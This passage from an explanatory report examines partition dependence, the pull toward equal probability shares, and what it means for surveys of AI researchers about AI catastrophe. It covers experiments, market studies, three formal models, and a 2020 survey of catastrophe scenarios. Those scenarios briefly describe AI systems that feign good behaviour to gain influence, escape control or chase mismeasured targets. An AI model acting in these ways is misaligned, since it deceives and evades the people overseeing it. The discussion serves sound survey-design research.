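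Experience has a similar effect on decisions that do not involve probabilities. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the grouping of options affected how people divided money among beneficiaries and spread their choices over a menu, but less so among people with more relevant experience.

### Skill with probabilities is not enough

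Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, lists studies that found partition dependence among attorneys, medical professionals, restaurant managers, options traders, professional forecasters, decision analysts and car mechanics. Suleymanov uses the term broadly, to include the unpacking effects that support theory describes. The list therefore shows that the choice of categories can affect even people with professional knowledge, but it does not show that a pull toward equal shares was the cause in every case.

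The options traders are the most informative example. An option is a contract whose value depends on how a price moves, so these traders deal with uncertainty for a living. When they knew the probabilities, their choices were consistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, but their choices still showed partition dependence when they had to judge the probabilities themselves.

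Most students got Fox and Levav's puzzles wrong shortly after training in probability, which also suggests that such training may not prevent the bias. A questionnaire designer should therefore distinguish between respondents who understand probability and respondents who know how likely the event is. The experiments with share indexes and flashing shapes show that knowing how likely the event is reduces the bias, but there is much less evidence that understanding probability does.

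### Markets and money

Economists have reason to doubt that such biases persist outside questionnaires. Mistakes in a market cost money, and traders with better judgement can profit from them, so prices might be free of a bias that most individuals have. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for partition dependence in four sets of market data.

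Most of the data came from prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract that pays $10 trades at $6.50, the price implies a 65% chance of the event. If the event is split into two contracts, their combined price should equal the price of the single contract.

The first study, described in the Journalist's Resource article of the same title, was a two-hour laboratory experiment in which 192 people traded contracts on financial, sporting and weather events. The researchers divided the range of possible outcomes for each event into four intervals. They then merged the two lowest intervals for one group of traders and the two highest for another, so each group had three contracts per event.

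One of the events was the temperature in Münster, Germany. In the group with separate contracts, prices in the last few trades implied probabilities of 35.4% for 20 to 23.9°C and 49.6% for 24°C or more, or 85% in total. In the other group, the price of a single contract for 20°C or more implied only 70.7%. On average, splitting an interval raised its price by 26.7 percentage points for financial events, 22.9 for sport and 14.9 for weather.

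These effects are large. With three contracts, the ignorance prior is 1/3 for a merged interval and 2/3 for its two halves together, a difference of 33 percentage points. Splitting an interval therefore moved prices by about 80% of that difference for financial events, 69% for sport and 45% for weather. These percentages are approximate because the prices in a market need not add up to 100%.

The effect was largest for financial events. This result and the share index study both count against Ding and Feldman's suggestion that financial judgements may be less open to partition dependence. Both experiments gave people an explicit set of intervals, whereas Ding and Feldman changed only the wording of a question. People may be more likely to adopt a partition when it is listed for them than when the wording only suggests it.

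In the second study, 456 people spent several weeks betting on basketball teams in the 2006 NBA playoffs and football teams in that year's World Cup. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* gives the example of the Miami Heat. One group traded separate contracts on the team winning 4 to 7 playoff games and winning 8 to 11, while another traded a single contract on 4 to 11. The researchers also asked the traders for their own probabilities. These still showed the bias, despite weeks of trading on a subject that was constantly in the news. The total for two separate intervals exceeded the probability for the merged one by a median of 20 percentage points in basketball and 15 in football.

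The other two studies used existing data, so nobody had randomly varied the partition. One covered 153 markets run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, in which traders bet on four economic indicators. The prices predicted the indicators adequately but were biased toward giving every interval on offer the same probability.

The last study examined 6.3 million starts by racehorses between 1992 and 2001. Bettors are known to put too much money on long shots, horses with little chance of winning. If they lean toward equal shares, this error should be larger in small races, because the ignorance prior is 1/5 in a race with five horses and only 1/11 in a race with eleven. The betting followed this pattern. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the experiments, because a poor horse may really have a better chance against four rivals than against ten. The comparison supports partition dependence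 only to the extent that it allows for this difference. Sonnemann and colleagues describe both sets of existing data only as "consistent with" the bias. They add that other theories could explain any one of their four studies, but none explains all four.

Money and trading did not remove partition dependence. They may have reduced it, but the experiments had no unpaid group for comparison. The laboratory design also gave traders little chance to correct the error. The two groups traded separately, so nobody could buy the merged contract in one market and sell its more expensive parts in the other for a guaranteed profit. A trader who noticed that a contract was overpriced could still sell it, but would lose money if the event happened.

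This is much stronger evidence that partitions affect decisions than the $50 bet on General Motors' share price, which did not replicate. It also suggests that paying respondents for accuracy is unlikely to reduce partition dependence much in an AI questionnaire, even on questions that resolve soon enough for the organisers to pay them. Payment can't work for a question about human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect it if extinction happened.

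### AI researchers and experienced forecasters

None of these experiments tested AI researchers, but they suggest that the partition will still affect experts' answers. How much expertise reduces the effect probably depends on the question.

In the experiments, people showed less bias when they knew about the quantity in question, such as the level of the NASDAQ or the frequency of triangles. AI researchers have such knowledge about some things, such as how quickly models have improved at writing software. But nobody has observed a series of AI catastrophes and counted how many began with misuse, an accident or a system escaping control. Researchers who divide probability among these causes may be closer to the students when they judged the Jakarta index than when they judged the NASDAQ. A single questionnaire could therefore produce little bias in answers about AI progress and a lot in answers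 about harm.

Unlike those students, most of whom knew that they knew nothing about Indonesian shares, many AI researchers have thought about catastrophic risk for years and hold firm opinions. Firm opinions may limit the bias whether or not they are correct. A researcher who is certain that the risk is negligible might write 0.1% on any form, while an undecided colleague's answer could change by many percentage points. If a group's answers barely change with the partition, this shows that its members have settled views, which may still be inaccurate.

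One person can also be more confident in some answers than in others. Suleymanov gives the example of someone who is confident that the S&P 500, an index of American shares, will end the year below 7,000, but much less confident about which range below 7,000 it will end in. Similarly, a researcher might have a considered view of the total risk of catastrophe but only a vague sense of how it divides among five causes. Asking for a probability for each cause and adding them up would then replace a fairly firm judgement with five weaker ones, each more easily influenced by the list.

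Experienced forecasters have a different kind of expertise. They have answered many questions whose outcomes are now known, so they can check whether the events they called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time. This could teach them not to give too much probability to unlikely options. But the outcomes don't show how they would have answered with a different list of options. A correction learned from one kind of question may also be wrong for another. If a forecaster thinks an option has a 5% chance, a bias toward equal probabilities would pull the answer toward 33% in a list of three but only toward 10% in a list of ten.

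Forecasters get almost no feedback on questions about catastrophe. A question about the year 2100 will not resolve in time for today's forecasters to learn from it, and an event that can happen only once does not provide the many outcomes needed to tell a biased forecast from an unlucky one. Habits learned elsewhere, such as looking up how often similar events have happened, may still help, but they help least when there are no similar events.

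Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) found in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* that answers shifted toward numbers suggested by the questions even when the questionnaire had been carefully designed.

The decision analysts' result gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be among experts. Their answers moved a quarter of the distance between the two ignorance priors. In the invented list of four AI outcomes, splitting catastrophe into two categories raises its combined ignorance prior from 25% to 40%. If AI researchers were as susceptible as the decision analysts, their average probability of catastrophe would rise by a quarter of those 15 points, or almost 4 points. An average of 10% would become about 14% without anyone changing their mind. If the researchers were as susceptible as the students judging the NASDAQ, the rise would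 be 7.5 points.

Differences in knowledge can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose that AI researchers and members of the public both underlyingly believe that some catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and that the form of the question pulls the researchers' answers a quarter of the way toward the ignorance prior and the public's half of the way. If the ignorance prior is 40%, the researchers will answer 17.5% and the public 25%, so the public will look more worried. If the question instead lists the catastrophe as one of 20 outcomes, the ignorance prior will be 5%, and the researchers will answer 8.75% and the public 7.5%. The researchers will then look more worried, although the two groups have the same underlying belief in both cases.

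## Explaining and calculating the bias toward equal shares

A figure such as "a quarter of the way toward the ignorance prior" measures the bias without explaining it. Questionnaire authors need to know the cause because the remedy depends on it. If respondents overlook possibilities, naming more of them should help, but if they start by giving every listed possibility an equal share, naming more changes those shares and can make the answers worse.

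Benjamin (2019), in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, lists several possible causes of partition dependence, and more than one may contribute. People may forget possibilities that a question doesn't mention, find the mentioned ones more vivid, read a broad category too narrowly, take the mention of a possibility as a hint that it is likely, or lean toward equal shares. Random error may also contribute.

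### Starting from equal shares

Fox and Clemen propose that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. Some respondents seem not to adjust at all. Fox and Levav mention a study in which Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin asked college students unfamiliar questions, such as how likely they were to get cancer by age 40. Many answered 50%, reasoning that it would either happen or not.

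In their last experiment, Fox and Levav told 71 MBA students that the Los Angeles Dodgers, who had won 65 games and lost 54, would play two home games against the New York Mets, who had the opposite record. One group estimated the probability that the Dodgers would win both games, assuming they won at least one. The other group assumed that the Dodgers would not lose both, which means the same but suggests the finer partition of four possible results. Counting cases gives 1/2 under the first wording and 1/3 under the second. The Dodgers' better record is a reason to adjust both figures upward.

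Most students did not simply report a count. Only 35% of the first group and 22% of the second answered exactly 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, compared with 93% in the puzzle about Mr Smith's children. But the wording still affected their answers. In the first group, 70% gave answers from 50% to 75%, and 11% gave answers from 25% to just under 50%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 35%. We would expect this pattern if people adjusted upward from different starting points.

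Equal shares also explain why so many people in the wording experiments gave exactly 1/7 or 5/7.

### Forgotten possibilities and vague categories

A longer description can remind people of possibilities they would otherwise miss. In *Framing Contingencies*, Ahn and Ergin (2007) imagine a health insurance policy with a $500 deductible for surgery. A second policy has a $500 deductible for a laminotomy (a spinal operation) and a $500 deductible for any other surgery. The cover is identical, but someone who had never thought about laminotomies might pay more for the second policy.

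Giving examples of a category can also lower the probability people assign to it. In an experiment that Benjamin describes, Sloman and colleagues found that people gave death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" a probability of 40%, but gave death from "any disease" 55%. The bias toward equal shares cannot explain this difference, because each description is a single category. Sloman and colleagues suggest that unusual examples draw attention away from typical ones. An AI questionnaire that illustrates "accidents" with unusual examples might therefore lower the probability people give to accidents.

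Fox and Clemen's business-school test suggested that forgetting is not the only cause of the bias. The median probability for Wharton was 60% with one rival category and 30% with five. Ahn and Ergin also point out that people who judge whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week have not forgotten the other six days.

Vagueness could have a similar effect to forgetting, though it can't explain every case of partition dependence. A respondent may not be sure whether "loss of control" includes an AI system that obeys its owner but harms everyone else. If people leave such borderline cases out of a broad category, they will give it too low a probability, and splitting it into well-defined parts will raise the total. Answers also depend on the partition when categories have exact boundaries, as days of the week and ranges of a share index do.

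### Hints from the author

Respondents may also think that the question's author chose the categories to be about equally likely. Suppose a form asks how many people will attend a conference and offers "under 200", "200 to 300" and "over 300". Someone who knows nothing about the conference can sensibly infer that the organisers expect about 250 people.

Following the list in this way is reasonable if the author knows more than the respondent and chose the categories with their likelihood in mind. If the author instead listed AI scenarios because they are distinct or worrying, the list is not evidence of how likely each one is. Averaging the answers of respondents who treat it as a forecast will not remove their error, because they have all seen the same list.

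The share-index test ruled out this explanation. Sonnemann and colleagues also guarded against it in their experimental betting markets on basketball and football by telling each group which contracts the other groups were trading.

People may use a list as a guide without dividing probability equally among its categories. Benjamin describes a 1976 experiment in which Olson asked students how often different numbers of boys would occur among 100 births. Both versions of the question had 11 categories. When the middle category was 45 to 55 boys, the median answer for it was 40%, while the correct probability is 68%. When it was exactly 50 boys, the median answer from a different group was 45%, while the correct probability is 8%. Students apparently gave the middle category a large share whatever it contained, so the position of a category can matter as well as the number of categories.

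### Random error

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow the rules of probability but make random mistakes. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by searching memory and counting the episodes in which it happened. Let P be the true proportion of such episodes, and let d be the chance of misreading any one of them. The average estimate is then:

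P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP

If P and d are both 10%, the person correctly counts nine-tenths of the episodes in which the event happened, which contributes 9%, but also wrongly counts a tenth of the episodes in which it didn't, which contributes another 9%. The average estimate is therefore 18%. Random mistakes push estimates of low probabilities up, because there are more episodes without the event to misread, and push estimates of high probabilities down.

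The model also explains why people give the parts of an event more probability in total than the whole event. Splitting an event into n parts raises the total by (n − 1)d, so with three parts and a d of 10%, the total rises by 20 percentage points. In the model, estimates for an event and its opposite still add up to 100% on average, as they roughly did in most of Ding and Feldman's questions.

Costello and Watts tested the model by combining people's answers in a way that should cancel the errors. For any events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of B equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A or B". People's individual answers showed the usual biases, but on average the two sums were almost equal.

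A pull toward 1/2 would cancel in the same way, so this does not show that noise is the cause. The noise formula equals (1 − 2d)P + 2d × 1/2, a weighted average of P and 1/2. Researchers therefore cannot use average answers to two-way questions to tell random error from a pull toward an equal share.

Many-way questions can distinguish noise from a bias toward equal shares. The noise formula depends on the event and not on the wording, so it cannot explain why people gave the warmest day a higher chance of being a weekday under the many-way wording. It also cannot explain why so many answers fell exactly on 5/7. The distinction is less clear for lists. If people make noisy estimates for each item and then scale them down to total 100%, their answers also move toward 1/n. With a d of 10%, an event that deserves 10% would receive 18% on a two-way question, 13.8% in a list of five and 10% in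 a list of ten.

### The mixture model

The simplest way to calculate partition dependence treats a stated probability as a weighted average of belief and an equal share. Clemen and Ulu proposed a model of this kind in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*:

stated probability = w × belief + (1 − w)/n

Here "belief" is the underlying belief, n is the number of possibilities in the partition, and w is the *weight on belief*, the share of the answer that comes from the belief. The partition has no effect if w is 1, and every possibility gets 1/n if w is 0. For an event that covers k of the n possibilities, the last term becomes (1 − w)k/n.

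Suppose someone believes that an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and that w is 0.8:

- On a two-way question, the answer is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%.
- In a list of five, it is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.
- In a list of ten, it is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 10% = 10%.

The list of ten gives the correct answer only because the belief happens to equal the ignorance prior. With a list of 20, the answer would be 9%, which is too low.

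If w is the same for two versions of a question, the gap between the answers is 1 − w times the gap between the ignorance priors. The gap between the decision analysts' answers was a quarter of the gap between the priors, which implies a w of 0.75. The students' answers about the NASDAQ imply a w of 0.5.

A w of 0.8 can arise because every respondent shifts a little toward 1/n, or because four-fifths of the group state their belief of 10% and the rest answer 1/n. Both produce the averages calculated above, so the averages alone cannot distinguish them. The median can, because it shifts if everyone shifts but stays at 10% in all three forms if only a fifth of the group answers 1/n.

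The model can also show when partition dependence is too weak to explain a surprising survey result. Benjamin discusses a 1990 study in which Viscusi asked a representative sample how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was 42.6, which is far too high. Benjamin points out that the question suggests two outcomes, cancer and no cancer, which would pull answers toward 50. But people who believed the risk was 10% would give an average answer of 42.6 only if w was below 0.2. With a w of 0.8, their belief would have to be about 41%. Unless the partition almost completely determined the answers, these people did overestimate the risk.

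### The log-odds model

Fox and Rottenstreich, and later See, Fox and Rottenstreich, adapted support theory to include the number of categories. They used odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10%, for example, corresponds to odds of 1/9. Fox and Levav give the formula as:

R = (n_f / n_a)^(1 − λ) × (s_f / s_a)^λ

R is the stated odds of the event in question, n_f is the number of categories that count as the event, and n_a is the number that count as its alternative. The supports s_f and s_a measure how strongly the evidence favours each side. The exponent λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1 and sets the relative influence of evidence and category counts. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a weighted average:

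ln R = (1 − λ) ln(n_f / n_a) + λ ln(s_f / s_a)

Researchers can measure support separately from probability. In a study by Tversky and Koehler that Ahn and Ergin describe, people rated the strength of basketball teams and estimated each team's chance of winning particular games. The strength ratings predicted the average probabilities almost perfectly.

We can calculate a person's answer from their belief by assuming that the ratio of supports equals the odds they believe in. For a belief of 10%, this ratio is 1/9. With a λ of 0.8, a two-way question gives odds of (1/1)^0.2 × (1/9)^0.8, or 0.172, which is a probability of 14.7%. In a list of five, the event is one category against four, so the odds are (1/4)^0.2 × (1/9)^0.8, or 0.131, and the probability is 11.6%.

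### Suleymanov's power model

In Suleymanov's model, people want to report probabilities close to their beliefs but also prefer to remain noncommittal. The most noncommittal answer gives every listed possibility the same probability.

Let p_i be the belief about possibility i and q_i the probability the person reports. Suleymanov measures the distance between report and belief with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of q_i × ln(q_i / p_i) over all the possibilities and is zero when the two match. *Entropy*, which is minus the sum of q_i × ln q_i, measures how evenly the report spreads probability. The person chooses the report that minimises:

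λ × divergence − (1 − λ) × entropy

Written out, this is the sum of q_i ln q_i − λ q_i ln p_i. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one possibility to another makes no difference, so ln q_i − λ ln p_i must be the same for all of them. This means that q_i is proportional to p_i raised to the power λ. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

q_i = p_i^λ / (p_1^λ + p_2^λ + … + p_n^λ)

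When λ is 1, people report their beliefs, and when it is 0, they give equal shares. A λ above 1 exaggerates differences between possibilities. Suleymanov also shows that preferring high entropy is mathematically the same as preferring to stay close to the ignorance prior. So we cannot tell from a good fit whether people want to be noncommittal or whether they start from equal shares and adjust too little.

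The model is a special case of support theory in which the support for an event is its believed probability raised to the power λ. When λ is below 1, the parts of an event have more combined support than the whole. For example, if λ is 0.8, an event with a believed probability of 20% has support of 0.276, but two halves at 10% each have combined support of 0.317.

The power model and the log-odds model give the same answers on two-way questions, and also on longer lists if the person thinks all the other possibilities are equally likely. Otherwise, the power model's answer depends on how the person's belief is spread over the rest of the list. The table applies all three models to a belief of 10%.

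| Form of question | Mixture model, w = 0.8 | Log-odds model, λ = 0.8 | Power model, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 18% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| List of five, others believed equally likely | 12% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| List of five, others believed to be 75%, 5%, 5% and 5% | 12% | 11.6% | 12.9% |
| List of ten, all believed equally likely | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The models differ much more for very unlikely events. If someone believes a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, the mixture model predicts an answer of 10.1% on a two-way question, while the other two predict 0.4%. The mixture model predicts an answer of (1 − w)/n even for an event someone considers impossible. For surveys about human extinction, the choice of model could therefore matter more than the exact value of w or λ.

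### What the models imply about other categories

Ahn and Ergin studied a more general version of support theory, in which each described event has a weight and its probability is that weight divided by the total for all the events on the list. They showed which rules of choice lead to this model when descriptions become progressively finer. For any fixed description, a person's choices must satisfy the standard conditions of expected utility theory, such as consistent rankings. The person must also follow a version of the sure-thing principle. If two bets differ only when some event happens, the choice between them must not depend on how the question describes the cases in which the event doesn't happen.

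One consequence is that splitting a third category should not change the ratio between the probabilities of two others. The power model has this property if λ stays the same, but the mixture model does not. Suppose someone believes two scenarios have probabilities of 10% and 30%. In the mixture model with w = 0.8, the answers are 12% and 28% in a list of five categories, and 10% and 26% in a list of ten, so the ratio rises from 2.3 to 2.6. In the power model with λ = 0.8, the ratio is 2.4 in both lists.

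### Testing the models on coin flips

Comparing the models with data is easier when the correct probabilities are known. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) asked people how often ten flips of a fair coin would produce various numbers of heads. They ran two experiments, one with 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh and the other with 308 students at the University of California, Berkeley.

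Every participant answered in four ways. In three, they gave probabilities that had to add up to 100% across a list: one list had all 11 possible numbers of heads, one had five categories (0–3, 4, 5, 6 and 7–10 heads), and one had three (0–4, 5 and 6–10 heads). In the fourth, they answered a separate question about each number of heads. The table shows the average answers for exactly five heads, whose true probability is 24.6%.

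| Form of question | Ignorance prior | Food-court customers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked separately | 50% | 39.4% | 34.3% |
| List of three | 33.3% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| List of five | 20% | 28.1% | 32.1% |
| List of eleven | 9.1% | 20.0% | 28.3% |

In both groups, the average fell as the number of categories rose. Vague categories cannot explain this, because "five heads" has only one meaning. Hints from the author are also unlikely to explain it, because the same people saw all the partitions.

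The answers to the separate questions did not have to add up to 100%, and their totals averaged 345% for the customers and 165% for the students. If people treat each question as a choice between "this number of heads" and "some other number", each answer moves toward 1/2, and the 11 answers add up to far more than 100%.

Suleymanov fitted the power model to the students' answers, assuming that their beliefs matched the true probabilities. The best single value of λ was about 0.69 for the students and about 0.23 for the food-court customers, indicating a much stronger bias toward equal shares among the customers. The students were more sophisticated about probability, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

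A single λ improved the fit overall but did not work for every list. The table shows the best λ for each form of question and the typical error, in percentage points, under three fixed values of λ. Suleymanov used one λ for all the separate questions.

| Form of question | Best λ | Error with λ = 1 (true probabilities) | Error with λ = 0.69 | Error with λ = 0 (equal shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
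| Asked separately | 0.70 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 36.3 |
| List of three | 0.05 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| List of five | 2.17 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| List of eleven | 0.82 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

For the list of three, equal shares fitted far better than a λ of 0.69. For the list of five, the true probabilities fitted better, and the best λ was well above 1. Suleymanov attributes this to people's confidence varying with the partition. The students may have been sure that five heads was more likely than the other four categories in the list of five, but unsure how it compared with the broad ranges in the list of three.

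Part of the problem may be the assumption that students believed the true probabilities. They gave five heads more than its true probability of 24.6% in every form, even in the list of eleven, where the ignorance prior is only 9.1%. They evidently overestimated this outcome for reasons other than the partition. In the list of five, the true probabilities range only from 17% to 25%, so only a large exponent can turn them into the 32% that students gave to five heads. When Suleymanov instead used beliefs inferred from the separate questions, the λ for this list fell from 2.17 to 1.39. But λ still ranged from 0.09 to 1.39 across the forms, so mistaken beliefs do not explain all the variation.

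The mixture model also needs different weights for different lists. If students believed the true probabilities, their average answer of 32.9% for five heads in the list of three implies a w of about 0.05. No w between 0 and 1 fits their answer in the list of five, because it was further from the ignorance prior than the true probability was.

Students gave the categories in the list of three 34.0%, 32.9% and 33.2%, which can be interpreted in two ways. In the power model, a λ near zero produces answers like these whatever people believe. In the more general model that Benjamin and colleagues use, a higher belief always produces a higher answer, so equal answers imply equal beliefs. Similarly, respondents who give each of five AI scenarios 20% may think the scenarios equally likely or have no opinion about them, and we can't tell which from their answers to that list.

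Estimates for unlikely outcomes do not clearly favour either model. The true probability of no heads is about 0.1%, but students asked about it separately gave an average of 4.3%. The mixture model predicts about 7% when w is about 0.86, the value that reproduces the students' total of 165%. The power model with a λ of 0.7 predicts 0.8%, and Suleymanov attributes the rest of the students' estimate to a real tendency to overestimate extreme events. The ratio between the probabilities of two listed outcomes gives the mixture model some support, because that model predicts a rise in the ratio, while the power model with a constant λ predicts none. Students gave five heads 1.75 times the probability of four heads in the list of five, and 1.87 times in the list of eleven. For the customers, the ratio rose from 1.3 to 1.6.

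Letting λ vary with the partition improves the fit, but Suleymanov acknowledges that this version may be too flexible. Someone who knows the λ for one list cannot predict the answers to another without an extra assumption, such as that all two-way questions have the same λ.

That assumption is doubtful when the questions are about different subjects. *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty* describes a study in which 36 basketball fans rated the evidence on each side of two-way questions and estimated probabilities. The researchers calculated an exponent for how strongly differences in evidence affected the answers. It differs from Suleymanov's λ because it applies to ratings of evidence instead of beliefs, but as with λ, a value near zero produces answers near 1/2. The exponent was 3.4 for the sizes of US states, 2.4 for temperatures and 1.7 for basketball games. People gave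 more extreme answers when a question seemed to have a knowable answer than when the outcome seemed to depend on chance. A question about whether current AI systems have some ability may differ in the same way from one about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so a λ measured on the first could be wrong for the second.

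## Writing a list of AI scenarios or outcomes

The weight on belief can change from one list to the next, so organisers cannot count on correcting the answers afterwards. They have more control while writing the list, when they decide how many categories to include, which to merge, whether to add a catch-all, and how many categories to give to good and bad outcomes. Each decision changes the ignorance priors, and organisers can use the mixture model to estimate roughly how much the answers will change as a result.

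### How many categories to list and which to merge

The respondent in the earlier example believes that an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and has a w of 0.8. If one of five listed outcomes is catastrophic, this person gives it 12%.

The organisers then decide to ask about the cause too, so they split the catastrophic category into three: misuse, an accident, and a system escaping control. Three of the seven categories are now catastrophic, and their combined ignorance prior is 3/7, or 42.9%. The respondent's three answers add up to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 42.9%, or 16.6%. The estimate has risen by more than a third, although the respondent's belief is the same.

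Splitting one of the harmless outcomes into three would have lowered the estimate instead:

| List | Ignorance prior for catastrophe | Stated probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Five categories, one catastrophic | 20% | 12% |
| Seven categories, three catastrophic | 42.9% | 16.6% |
| Seven categories, one catastrophic | 14.3% | 10.9% |
| Fifteen categories, three catastrophic | 20% | 12% |

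The total for catastrophe depends on the fraction of categories that are catastrophic, and a longer list changes the total only if it changes that fraction. Splitting each of the five original outcomes into three, as in the last row, brings the answer back to 12%, but few people could weigh 15 outcomes against each other.

An easier solution is to have respondents answer in two steps, first dividing 100% among the five outcomes and then dividing the catastrophic outcome's share among its three causes. Suppose the respondent's 10% consists of 5% for misuse, 3% for an accident and 2% for an escape. In the list of seven, the model predicts answers of 6.9%, 5.3% and 4.5%. In the two-step version, it predicts 5.6%, 3.7% and 2.7%, which add up to 12%. The second step still makes the answers for the three causes more similar, but it cannot change their total unless respondents go back and revise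 their first answer.

Organisers should decide which total probability readers are most likely to quote, and ask for it before asking about its parts. Merging categories makes sense if the results will only ever report them together, or if respondents can barely tell them apart. Separate categories are useful if someone will act on the difference, as a government might if misuse and accidents call for different laws. People may read a merged category too narrowly, but a description that names its parts reduces this risk without asking for a separate answer for each part.

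### A survey in which six categories received similar shares

In 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which kinds of AI catastrophe they found most likely, and 75 replied. The results came out in 2021. Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then gave probabilities to five scenarios and to "other scenarios". Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the five:

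- AI quickly advances from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and one or a few systems act on goals that nobody tested properly.
- Many AI systems behave well in order to gain influence, then pursue their real goals when something unusual happens.
- AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, at the expense of what people actually want.
- AI leads to a war between countries.
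- People misuse AI, for example to build weapons or entrench a dictatorship.

With six categories, an equal share is 16.7%.

| Category | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five named scenarios | 10% to 12.5% | 15% to 18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |

The means for all five named scenarios were within two percentage points of an equal share. Means are the right figures for this comparison because the medians of separate categories need not add up to 100%, and here they add up to 82.5% at most.

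The first three of the six scenarios all involve powerful AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Respondents' combined probability for these three had a median of 50%, which equals the ignorance prior for three of six categories. This doesn't by itself show that experts attribute half the risk to misaligned AI, because respondents with no opinion would produce the same figure by giving every category an equal share, and their figure would change if the list were divided differently.

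Strong disagreement could also explain these results, because the average of very different answers can be close to an equal share for each category even when nobody's own answer is. For example, if six equally large groups were each certain of a different category, every category would average 16.7% without any partition dependence.

The individual answers support this explanation. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. But 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, and 51% did so for at least two. Astral Codex Ten also points out that respondents tended to favour scenarios from their own field. People in policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while people in technical research were somewhat more worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong targets.

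Under the mixture model, the low answers limit how strong the bias could have been. In a list of six, no answer can be lower than (1 − w)/6, so anyone who gave a scenario 5% or less must have had a w of at least 0.7. This rules out a very strong pull toward equal shares for about three-quarters of respondents, but not a pull as strong as the decision analysts', whose w was 0.75. The power model sets no such limit, because under it people can give very low probabilities to scenarios they think very unlikely.

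On average, the researchers' answers for a category differed from its mean by between 9 and 18 percentage points, compared with about 28 points in the imaginary case of six camps. The researchers were therefore less divided than the camps, but we can't tell whether their beliefs were more moderate or the list made their answers more alike. Their confidence in their answers was also low, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the bias is usually stronger when people are less confident.

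Disagreement probably explains much of the result, but there could also be a moderate bias. A *split-form test*, which randomly gives respondents different partitions of the same question, could separate the two. Half the researchers would see the original six categories, and the other half would see four: misaligned AI, war, misuse and other scenarios. The description of "misaligned AI" would include the three original scenarios it replaces, so that both groups read about the same possibilities.

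The ignorance prior for misaligned AI would be 50% in the first group and 25% in the second. Suppose that respondents' underlying beliefs average 50%:

| Explanation | Average for misaligned AI, six categories | Average for misaligned AI, four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only (w = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Disagreement and a moderate bias (w = 0.75) | 50% | 44% |
| Equal shares only (w = 0) | 50% | 25% |

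The original form gives the same result in every row, so the published data cannot distinguish between the rows. A test with only 75 people could easily miss a moderate bias, because chance differences between two groups of about 37 could hide a six-point gap.

### Whether to add a catch-all

Specialists in this survey gave "other scenarios" an average of 25%, more than any of the five named scenarios. Some described what they had in mind, and most of these scenarios had never appeared in a public write-up, so the specialists thought the list was missing a good deal. Without an "other" option, they would have had to divide that 25% among the named scenarios, and each would have looked more likely than they thought it was.

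A list of AI scenarios should nearly always include a catch-all, because nobody can name every way events might unfold. But the answer people give for it is probably a poor measure of what the list leaves out. The catch-all is a single category however many possibilities it covers, and the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment gave theirs too little probability to account for the causes missing from the list.

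Suppose w was 0.8 for the researchers. An average answer of 25% for "other scenarios" then implies an average belief of 27.1%. If a new edition of the survey listed three of those other scenarios by name, the possibilities that "other scenarios" used to cover would take up four of the nine categories. With beliefs unchanged, their total would rise to 0.8 × 27.1% + 0.2 × 44.4%, or 30.6%. The combined ignorance prior of the three misaligned-AI scenarios would fall from 50% to 33.3%, and an average answer of 50% for them would become 46.7%. Readers comparing the two editions might conclude that researchers had become less worried about misaligned AI.

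If a list includes both catastrophes and other outcomes, a single catch-all such as "other" could cover either, so the total probability of catastrophe can't be calculated. The organisers can instead offer "another catastrophe" and "another outcome without a catastrophe", although each option adds a category to the partition. The two-step method needs only one catch-all in each step.

A questionnaire can also include a blank line for respondents to add their own scenarios. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,345 AI researchers rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that only 115 added an "other" option, and 75% of those thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Adding a scenario takes effort, so the low number does not show that the other respondents thought the list was complete.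 However, adding an item to a list of ratings takes no probability away from the other items.

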